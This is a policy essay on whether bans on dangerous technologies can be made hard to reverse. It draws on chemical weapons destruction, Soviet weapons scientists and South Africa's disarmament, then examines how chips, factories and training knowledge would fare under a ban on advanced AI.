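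### What happens to a chemical weapons factory

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that members follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention defines a production facility as any equipment or building that a country has designed, built or used since 1946 for the final stage of making a chemical weapon, or for filling munitions. This definition generally excludes factories that make ingredients with ordinary uses and those that can make less than a tonne a year.

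| Step | Deadline for original members | What the country must do |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | List each factory's owners since 1946, its output, buildings, special equipment and spare parts |
| Closure | 90 days | Disconnect the production equipment, block the pipes and cut off heavy road and rail traffic |
| Destruction | 10 years | Physically destroy all the equipment and buildings |
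| Conversion, if members approve it | 6 years | Destroy the specialised equipment and remove any special features of the buildings |
| Inspection after conversion | 10 years from conversion | Let inspectors in at any time and report every year |

The closure rules in OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* prevent a country from keeping a factory ready for use. Staff may maintain it only for safety reasons and may not replace process equipment. Inspectors seal the machinery and can visit up to four times a year at 48 hours' notice. A closed factory can therefore start to deteriorate years before demolition.

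A country can ask to convert a factory to peaceful use only in exceptional cases of "compelling need". It must explain how it will avoid leaving a standby capability, and the convention's members decide on each request. A converted factory may not make or use any chemical on the two strictest of the convention's three lists, and it needs special permission to make any other highly toxic chemical.

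The convention even requires that turning a converted factory back to weapons production be at least as hard as converting any other peaceful factory that doesn't handle the most dangerous chemicals. But this legal minimum may not be very high in a country with a large chemical industry.

### What the factories left behind

Fourteen countries declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. By the end of 2018, they had destroyed 74 and converted 23. Some members, including Syria, had joined after the original ten-year deadline. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, reports that seven of the converted factories remain under OPCW monitoring. Members also destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of weapons they had declared,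 and the United States finished last, in July 2023.

The convention passes the decay test for specialised capacity more clearly than any other ban examined so far. Its effect on the reversal cost is harder to judge, because it gives every member the right to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes and requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic development. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 inspections of ordinary industry in more than 80 countries. In Britain, officials contact about 350 organisations a year for information about their chemical activities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

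These inspections can reveal misuse, but they don't reduce what the industry can do. Its engineers still handle toxic and corrosive materials every day, and its suppliers still make the pumps and vessels for that work. A government that wanted chemical weapons again would have to rebuild the final stages of production and relearn any skills specific to them. But it could recruit most of the people it needed from existing companies, much as illegal producers of CFC-11 relied on a legal industry.

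No government is known to have wanted to resume large-scale production and given up because of the cost, so there is no direct evidence that dismantling capacity has helped the convention last. Stigma, inspection and doubts about the weapons' military value could explain why the ban has mostly held.

Syria is the clearest case of a member that did not want to give up its chemical weapons. It joined in 2013 under international pressure, and the OPCW verified in January 2016 that everything it had declared had been destroyed, including more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. But inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and Syrian forces continued their chemical attacks, some of them with chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical. Losing the declared stockpile probably limited the scale of these attacks.

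Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities have found a cache of undeclared weapons from the old programme, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September 2026. Inspectors have also visited at least two other sites that Syria perhaps should have declared, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The total of 97 factories may therefore be incomplete.

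### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay. The United States feared they would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. It responded with Cooperative Threat Reduction, a group of programmes that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had championed. Some paid for dismantling missiles and guarding nuclear material, and others tried to give the scientists civilian work.

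Much of the money for scientists went through two international science centres, in Moscow and Kyiv, which began funding research projects in 1994 and 1995. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the Moscow centre had sent $1 billion from the United States and other donors to former Soviet weapons laboratories and offered civilian research to tens of thousands of experts. The centre's life-science projects cost $234 million and involved about 10,000 people, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That is roughly $23,000 a person over almost two decades, which could supplement a salary but was too little to pay for a new career.

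The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* explains that the programmes drifted from their original purpose of creating permanent jobs outside the weapons complex because short research contracts were easier to arrange and gave officials better numbers to show Congress. The programmes never created more than a few thousand new jobs. Many contracts went to younger experts who expected to stay in the weapons complex. Some American partners also offered work that made little use of the scientists' training, which one scientist compared to asking the nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos to make nappies.

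Auditors found similar problems in a separate Energy Department programme, which claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists and created 2,790 jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to about 6,450 of these scientists and found that more than half had never claimed weapons experience and about 15% were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger staff. The department had counted 350 new jobs at one institute, but officials there knew of only 160, most of them part-time.

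The programmes probably preserved more skill than they dispersed. The National Academies noted in a 1996 assessment that most of the scientists the Moscow centre funded still worked at institutes that developed weapons, and might still be working on weapons part of the time. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, told Lincoln Daily News (2011) that by supporting these institutes the centre had probably undone whatever good it did.

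Some skills did move abroad. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and nobody knows how many went to countries that wanted such weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that the former director of one institute, desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. Experts could also pass on their knowledge at home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift towards training foreign specialists inside the former Soviet Union. In 1998, for example, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds.

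None of these evaluations measured whether the scientists' weapons skills declined, because the programmes were meant to stop knowledge from spreading, not to make it fade. The simplest way to stop the spread was to pay the scientists to stay where they were. Making the knowledge fade would have meant breaking up the institutes, which risked sending unemployed experts to foreign buyers. Governments that ban a dangerous technology may have to choose between containing knowledge and letting it fade, at least until the experts retire.

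Both centres have since lost important backers. Russia decided to leave the Moscow centre by 2011, and the United States ordered its withdrawal from the Kyiv centre in January 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center*.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six bombs and was working on a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk, who took office that year, ended the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium, and the government joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Officials destroyed the design documents before de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in March 1993. International inspectors later checked the production records and found no sign that any bomb material was missing.

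South Africa did most of what a strict treaty would have required, although no treaty made it do so. It closed the plant that had enriched the uranium for its bombs, and later a second, larger plant. It also filled in the shafts it had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests.

But South Africa kept its civil nuclear industry, including a power station near Cape Town and a research reactor. It also kept the uranium from the bombs, in storage under international inspection, and used some of it to make medical isotopes. Closing its enrichment plants would by itself put South Africa near level four on the VERTIC study's five-level scale of irreversibility. The stored uranium lowers that to about level two, because a government willing to defy the inspectors could make new bomb cores without enriching any more uranium.

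Some of the expertise also remained available. In 2004 South African police seized equipment for a uranium enrichment plant that a smuggling network had been building for Libya. Some of the businessmen involved had earlier supplied South Africa's own programme.

South Africa has stayed disarmed for more than thirty years. No later government has shown any wish to rebuild the bombs, so the cost of doing so has not mattered. Its disarmament is good evidence that a state can get rid of weapons, plants and documents within a few years, but weak evidence that losing them keeps it disarmed.

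### When the teams break up

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and lacks the chemical treaty's rules for dismantling factories. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a huge weapons programme anyway. That programme shrank in the 1990s because money ran out and political support disappeared. It therefore shows what can happen to knowledge when an organisation falls apart without a treaty to manage the process.

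In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several past bioweapons programmes. She found that the working knowledge belonged largely to teams, whose members depended on one another's experience and on managers who kept them together. When a team broke up, its members took away separate pieces of knowledge that were hard to recombine. After the Soviet Union moved production of one weapon to a new site in Kazakhstan, the staff there needed years to make the process work, even though they had the documents and experienced colleagues from older sites. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on the organisation than on individual experts.

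If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the grants to Soviet institutes may have slowed the loss of biological weapons knowledge by keeping some teams together. Her evidence is limited, though, because the weapons programmes she studied were secret and their records are incomplete. Several also suffered from bad management and political interference, so it is hard to tell how much of their difficulty came from missing skills.

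The main objection is that biotechnology has changed since those programmes closed, so a new programme would start from a higher level of general skill. Universities and companies train far more people in laboratory work than they did in the 1980s, and better equipment has made many routine tasks easier. Ouagrham-Gormley and others reply that new tools also take practice to use well, and that a team still has to learn to work together.

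Both sides can be right if reversal gets harder for some years and then easier, as in the simple model of decay and outside progress. Nobody has good enough data to tell when that turning point comes or whether it has already passed.

### What negotiators can reach

Specialised factories are the easiest part of a banned technology for a treaty to remove. Negotiators can list them, inspectors can seal them and watch the demolition, and few people outside the weapons programme have a reason to defend them. A treaty can also remove bomb material if its owner agrees to give it up. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from retired warheads and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. Ritchie notes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that the parts of Cooperative Threat Reduction that eliminated weapons and materials were more successful than some other parts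 of the programme.

People are much harder to deal with. A government can close a laboratory, but it can't order the staff to forget their work, and it has reason to worry about where they will go next. Dual-use industry is harder still, because it has owners, customers and workers in nearly every country. Few countries would have joined the chemical weapons treaty if it had shut down their chemical plants, so the negotiators guaranteed the industry's rights and provided for inspections instead.

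Negotiators can get specialised plants demolished, but they can rarely remove the people with the expertise or the dual-use industry. The more closely the remaining industry resembles the banned one, the less time demolition adds to rebuilding. That extra time is useful only if inspectors keep checking the remaining industry for as long as the ban lasts.

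## If advanced AI were banned, would computing power run down?

Advanced AI depends on compute, the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI models. If a ban cut off the supply of new chips, the existing ones would slowly wear out. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute, and the amount needed has fallen much faster than chips fail. Chip factories might shrink too, though probably not by much if people could still legally run existing models. Chip designs would last longest, but they are useful only while some factory can still make the chips.

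### How long do the chips last?

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Estimates of their working life range from one year to more than eight. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, estimates one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google engineer. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that claim to an anonymous investor's social media post. The engineer offered no failure data and had apparently been paid for the interview, which is an incentive to sound confident.

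The companies that make and run the chips describe much longer lives. Google has said some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still fully used. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief said GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. These companies benefit if chips seem durable, and none said how many had failed.

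The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 of its GPUs installed before 2016, of which 4,220, or about 22%, failed. That is equivalent to a steady failure rate of about 3.5% a year over seven years, but many failures came at around three and a half years, and engineers linked them to faulty resistors on the circuit boards. Titan had room for about 19,200 GPUs, but the records cover more than 30,000, so the operators must have installed over 10,000 replacements. Some of the GPUs they removed had not failed, so 22% may understate how many would have failed if left in place.

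Cooling also affected how long GPUs lasted. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same data, found that GPUs at the top were less likely to survive. Goedecke notes that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom section lasted three years.

Modern AI chips use more power and may fail more often. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days in 2024, and faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. That works out at about 9% of the chips a year, the rate AFP (2025) reports. But a fault that interrupts work does not always destroy the chip. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that another system with newer GPUs had lost only 320 GPU-hours of useful work to errors in total, because operators could usually clear the errors with a reset. The study still recommends 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures on larger systems.

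A ban that also stopped the supply of spare parts could run down compute much faster than one that stopped only new chips. IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and much of the failed equipment had to go back to the vendor. Without repairs, IBM would have lost between a fifth and almost half of the hardware in those clusters in a year.

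Chips lose value much faster than they wear out. The big cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, according to theCUBE Research. AFP reports that AI chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three or four years. An investor quoted in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) says the hardware is worthless in as little as three years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) attributes the loss mainly to newer chips doing far more work for the same electricity. The price of renting an H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025.

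A ban on new AI chips would remove the competition from newer designs, so owners would have good reason to keep their old chips running. This includes chips used to train the largest models. The research group Epoch AI found that recent chip designs were last used to train such models a median of 3.9 years after their release. Developers stopped using them because better chips had become available, which a ban would prevent.

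### Chip losses against better methods

If a ban stopped production of all new AI chips, and 9% of the remaining chips failed each year and weren't repaired, 62% would be left after five years (0.91⁵) and 39% after ten. At Titan's average failure rate, 84% would be left after five years and 70% after ten.

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same AI result with less compute, could easily offset this loss. If 91% of the chips are left after a year, methods have to become about 1.1 times as efficient (1/0.91) to make up for it, which is progress of about 10% a year.

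Measured progress has been much faster than that. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. The estimate is uncertain, but even a halving every 14 months, the slow end of its range, would be a gain of about 80% a year.

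A later study suggests that researchers might progress more slowly under a ban that allowed only small training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012–2023. Together, the innovations they tested improved training efficiency less than tenfold. They estimated the total gain for small models at less than a hundredfold, compared with earlier estimates of about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute.

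The table combines a 9% yearly loss of chips with several rates of algorithmic progress. It shows what the remaining chips could do, as a multiple of what the whole stock could do on the first day of the ban.

| Algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Enough to cancel the loss | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tenfold in 11 years | 23% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
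| A hundredfold in 11 years | 52% | 5.1 | 26 |
| Halving every eight months | 183% | 113 | about 13,000 |

Nobody knows whether the pace in the bottom row could last a decade, especially under a ban, so that row shouldn't be read as a forecast. But even if progress were only 23% a year, the remaining chips could do more after five years than the full stock could at the start. About 19% of the chips would have to fail each year to cancel that progress.

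The calculation also assumes a steady rate of failure. If most chips failed together in their eighth or tenth year, as Titan's faulty boards tended to fail in their fourth, better methods could not help much, because too little hardware would be left to run them on. Nobody has run a large stock of modern AI chips for ten years. Owners could make the stock last longer by using broken machines for parts, or by switching some chips off and keeping them as spares, which would protect those chips from years of heat.

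In the earlier model of decay against outside progress, progress therefore probably outpaces the decay of compute, at least for the first several years. This would change if a ban also stopped research on methods, but whether it did would depend on what happened to the researchers rather than the chips.

### Factories and designs

Chip factories can last much longer than the chips they make. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, has said the great majority of the machines it sold over the past thirty years are still in use. The machines need spare parts and constant maintenance, but any customer still buying chips helps pay for that.

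Manufacturers can also adapt a factory to make a different generation of chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, labels each generation in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Its executives said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and sharing capacity between three generations. It was also adding capacity for much older types, such as those in cars and camera sensors.

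Losing the ability to develop new generations of chips would be more serious. TSMC says that developing a generation, building the factories and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. A long ban could break up some of the teams that do this, and a returning industry might then wait most of a decade for its next generation, though it could still make the old ones.

A chip design is a set of computer files, so it can survive indefinitely, but engineers write it for a particular manufacturing process. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 with a version of its 5 nm process. If TSMC had converted all of its 5 nm equipment to other uses by the time a ban ended, engineers would have to adapt the design to a newer process or start again. The old files would become less useful as the rest of the industry progressed. But the engineers who design phone and computer chips would know the newer process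 well, so a replacement would probably be better than the original.

### How much of the chip industry depends on AI?

The factories would need other customers to survive a strict ban, so it matters how much of their output goes to AI. That share differs greatly between parts of the supply chain. In an AI chip, a step called advanced packaging joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. Epoch AI estimated how much of the processors, memory and packaging the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. For 2026, The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis. TSMC's revenue figures are in its July 2026 call and in Futurum Group's *TSMC Q4 FY 2025 Results and FY 2026 Outlook Signal AI-Led Growth*.

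| What AI takes a share of | Period | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| World output of 3–5 nm processors | 2025 | about 12% |
| Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory | 2025 | over 90% |
| TSMC's revenue (AI accelerators) | 2025 | high teens |
| TSMC's 3 nm output | 2026 | just under 60% |
| TSMC's 3 nm output | 2027 (projected) | 86% |
| TSMC's revenue (all high-performance computing) | April–June 2026 | 66% |

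The jump from 12% to almost 60% reflects both a real increase and a change in what is measured. In 2025 most AI chips still used the 5 nm generation, while phone chips filled the 3 nm lines. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD began moving their AI chips to 3 nm. The 12% also looks low compared with AI customers' share of TSMC's revenue, since 12% of 3–5 nm output would bring in less than a tenth of that revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the estimate leaves out several designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Huawei. AI customers also pay TSMC for packaging, which would raise their share of its revenue.

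The 66% overstates AI's share because high-performance computing includes processors for ordinary computers and game consoles, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* points out. The other figures allow a rough estimate. The 3 nm generation brought in 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so AI chips made with it would account for about 18% of the total. Many AI chips still use 5 nm, which brought in another 33%. AI's total share is therefore probably at least a quarter, and it is growing.

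### A ban on building AI or a ban on using it

A ban on training more advanced models would leave most of this demand in place if companies could still run existing ones. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) attribute the shortage of compute to soaring use of AI as well as better models. They report that the AI company Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 and could have added more with more chips. TSMC says that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are also raising demand for ordinary processors.

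The same chips can usually both train and run models. If a ban covered only training, companies could use their training chips to serve customers, keep ordering replacements, and move the chips back to training when the ban ended. Similarly, a country can give up nuclear weapons but keep enriching uranium for its power stations. Computing power would probably keep growing during the ban, though perhaps more slowly than it does now.

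If governments instead banned advanced AI altogether, including its use, TSMC could lose a large part of its revenue. Even if it lost all its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes chips for ordinary computers that a ban would not affect, the rest of its business would bring in about $55 billion a year at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. That is close to the whole company's revenue in 2021, when it was already making the world's most advanced chips, largely for phones. SemiAnalysis calculates that TSMC invested $98 billion between 2019 and 2022, and that for over a decade only Apple could afford to pay in advance for its newest capacity.

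So the industry would shrink but could still make advanced chips. It would have too many factories, many of them new and not yet paid for. TSMC would probably cancel much of the $60–64 billion it planned to invest in 2026, and new generations of chips would then arrive more slowly. But Apple and other phone makers would still want them, and TSMC says customers are already planning phone chips for the generation due in 2028.

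Packaging and high-bandwidth memory would lose the most business, since AI uses almost all of both. Memory companies could switch to ordinary memory, which AI has made scarce and expensive. Some packaging lines would have no obvious customer and might close. But TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. Rebuilding would be slower if the equipment makers and trained staff had gone, but the delay looks like a few years.

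Once packaging and memory were available again, the factories that make phone chips could supply the processors. SemiAnalysis estimates that redirecting a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for phones would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's latest Rubin GPUs. That is over 40 times as many chips as Meta used to train Llama 3. An AI chip ships about four months after the factory makes its processor, so the first new chips could arrive within a year of a decision to resume.

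The existing AI chips would be more vulnerable than the factories. Scientific computing could use some of them, but probably only a small part of the stock. Owners would have no legal use for the rest, so they would save money on electricity by switching them off, and might scrap them to free up the buildings. A ban could therefore destroy capacity much faster than wear would. Many less powerful chips would remain in homes and offices, and Fortune (2025) describes proposals to link such chips, including those in game consoles, into networks for AI. These networks are slower than a data centre, so they would be poorly suited to training the largest models.

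### The neural-network revival

For a long period, most AI researchers neglected neural networks, one of the field's main technologies, while hardware improved. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used one to read handwritten digits. But larger networks were hard to train on the computers of the time, and from the mid-1990s most researchers preferred other methods. A small group, including Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, kept working on them.

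Meanwhile, people who played video games were paying for better graphics. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of points at once, and training a neural network requires similar arithmetic. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made it much easier to program its GPUs for other work. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng showed in 2009 that a GPU could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor.

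In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to identify objects in photographs. Their network, AlexNet, was in many ways a much larger version of LeCun's. They trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that had sold for about $500 each. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

Most of the field soon switched to neural networks, and companies began to spend heavily on them. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the compute used to train leading AI systems had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Growth sped up because researchers were using more chips, including capacity that had been available for years, not because chips had begun to improve faster.

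Besides better hardware, AlexNet had newer training techniques and 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from, a collection that did not exist before 2009. No government had banned neural networks. Researchers had neglected them partly because they worked poorly on the hardware of the time. Better hardware removed that reason for neglect, but it would not remove the reasons for a ban.

### Would AI leap ahead when a ban ended?

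Some people oppose a pause in AI because they fear an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up when a technology is halted while its inputs keep improving. If chips improved during a five-year pause, developers could train far larger models almost as soon as it ended, and society would have less time to adjust than if progress had been steady.

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts study mentioned earlier, looked for this pattern in other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of technical progress. He found no good example of a steady trend, then a halt caused by something outside the technology, then unusually fast growth driven by better inputs.

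The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until the late 1950s. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the pre-war trend before progress paused again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but Heninger excluded them because the pauses had technical causes. He would presumably exclude neural networks for the same reason.

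Heninger's search covered several hundred graphs, but it is weaker evidence against overhang than that number suggests. Only a handful of technologies have ever been halted from outside and then fully released, so most of the graphs could not have shown the pattern. One of that handful partly fits. A reader suggested another case, the growth of the American navy after the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s that limited warships. Heninger found that the data seemed to show an overhang for the United States, but not for most other powers. He also found errors of up to a factor of ten in the data, and the Second World War would have led the United States to build a large fleet with or without the treaties.

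The American return to ground-launched cruise missiles may be a better example, because the Army gained all the Navy's improvements to the Tomahawk at once. But nobody has measured how large that gain was, and it came from a closely related weapon rather than from cheaper inputs.

Heninger suggests three reasons why overhang is rare. One is that bans seldom end completely. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and in 1975 they resumed them under strict guidelines. A government that lifted an AI ban would probably keep some limits too, which is a good reason to doubt that a sudden leap would follow. But some bans do end. Heninger cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff, which found that only about 40% of policies American states adopted by narrow referendum votes were still in force after a few decades. And while a ban lasts, growing potential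 makes breaking it more tempting.

Another reason is that money and talented people leave. Heninger argues that new technologies depend on hype, which a ban dispels. Neural networks once lost their hype, and most researchers stayed away for more than a decade. But three people with two gaming graphics cards were enough to revive the field, and money followed within a few years. The argument also fits AI less well than when Heninger made it in 2023, because companies now earn large revenues from AI. Investors deciding whether to return after a ban would know that customers had already paid for the product.

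Heninger's remaining reason, that demand for the input falls, is stronger now. Gamers paid for the chips that revived neural networks, so progress in chips did not depend on AI then. Today AI uses more than half of TSMC's newest high-volume production and nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A strict ban would therefore slow progress in chips far more than the neglect of neural networks did. A ban that let people run existing models would slow it much less, because AI companies would still be the chipmakers' best customers.

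Heninger also cites nuclear power as a technology that nobody expects to leap ahead. Reactors were getting cheaper quickly in the 1960s, but even people who want looser regulation do not expect them to return to that trend and become a million times cheaper. The comparison has limits, because concrete, steel and labour have not improved the way chips have. Nuclear builders also had to relearn their trade, as the French and American projects showed, whereas chipmakers would have stayed in practice.

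An overhang would not make up for the time lost to a ban. After a five-year halt, AI might advance unusually fast for a year or two and still be less capable than if development had never stopped, as happened with the land speed record. Even without that burst of progress, better chips and methods could make a ban easier to reverse each year. Training a model as good as the best one at the start of the ban would cost less, so more companies and governments could afford it.

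## Would the knowledge of how to build advanced AI fade?

After a ban, chips and factories would be of little use to the AI industry unless someone still knew how to train models. A long ban would break up the teams that do this now, and some of their skill and private records would probably be lost. But trained models hold much of the same knowledge, and people can copy them exactly. The models can also already do part of the work of building their successors, which whaling ships and reactors never could.

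### Where the knowledge is

| Where it is | What it holds | What a long ban would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Designs, equations and results | Very little, because thousands of copies exist |
| Code | Working software for training models | It would survive, but stop running on newer chips and systems within several years |
| Company records | Training data, logs and failed experiments | Nothing while somebody keeps them, but a company could delete them in a day |
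| People | Judgement about how to run very large training jobs | Practice would fade over years, and people would retire over decades |
| Trained models | Much of the published knowledge, and the ability to write and fix code | Nothing, as long as somebody keeps a copy and enough chips to run it |

Company records matter more than they used to, because AI companies now publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. The leading companies therefore have knowledge they think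 is worth hiding, and a company that closed under a ban might never publish it.

Any training records that survive should be unusually complete, because a training job is a computer program and the files that control it specify almost every step. The workers who made Fogbank relied on an impurity that nobody had written down, but an AI company that keeps its code, settings and data also keeps the details its engineers never noticed. The data are the most likely part to go missing, since they are expensive to store and may expose the owner to copyright claims.

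### What a large training run takes

Published accounts of large training runs show that much of the work is craft. In 2022 Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta trained a language model called OPT-175B on 992 GPUs and published the team's logbook as well as a paper. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the job by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, shot up instead of falling, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and made it learn in smaller steps. They had to judge when to step in and how far back to go.

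Google had similar trouble with its PaLM model in the same year. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues report that the loss jumped on about 20 occasions during training. Each time, they went back about 100 steps and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, which prevented the jump from recurring at that point. They suspected that the skipped data were faulty, but when they trained on the same batches from a different starting point, the loss did not jump. They had found a remedy without fully understanding why it worked, which is typical of tacit knowledge, but anyone could use it once they had published it.

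Engineers have since built much of this craft into software. Meta's training run for Llama 3 in 2024 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. The team had to intervene substantially by hand only three times, because its software found the faulty machines and restarted the job. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model without having to go back to an earlier copy. At the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, most of the skill likewise ended up in the equipment and organisation, but software is much easier to preserve than a factory.

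Choosing the data is harder to automate. About half of Llama 3's training text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was in languages other than English. Meta chose these proportions by training many small models on different mixtures. It published the proportions but not the text, so another team would have to collect and filter its own.

Few people have done this work at the largest scale, though nobody seems to have counted them. The OPT paper has 19 authors, the DeepSeek-V3 report about 200 and the Llama 3 paper more than 500. Many of them worked on data, testing or safety and never ran the main training run. A few thousand worldwide is probably a generous guess. That is still far more than the fifty to seventy good weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted in the United States.

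### How quickly newcomers caught up

New companies have learned to do large training runs within a few years, which suggests that these runs don't depend mainly on skills that only a few veterans can teach. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023, and by January 2025 its R1 model was about four months behind the best American one. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, also started in 2023.

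Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download, copy and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. For each open-weight model, he counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of many tests to the day the developer released the open-weight model's parameters.

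| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best public model, and Ergo was 177 days behind. If every closed model and private record had vanished that day, the best remaining model would have been about as good as the best public model was at the start of September.

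Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's index shows an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares scores on 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. The private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer. All these estimates are still under a year.

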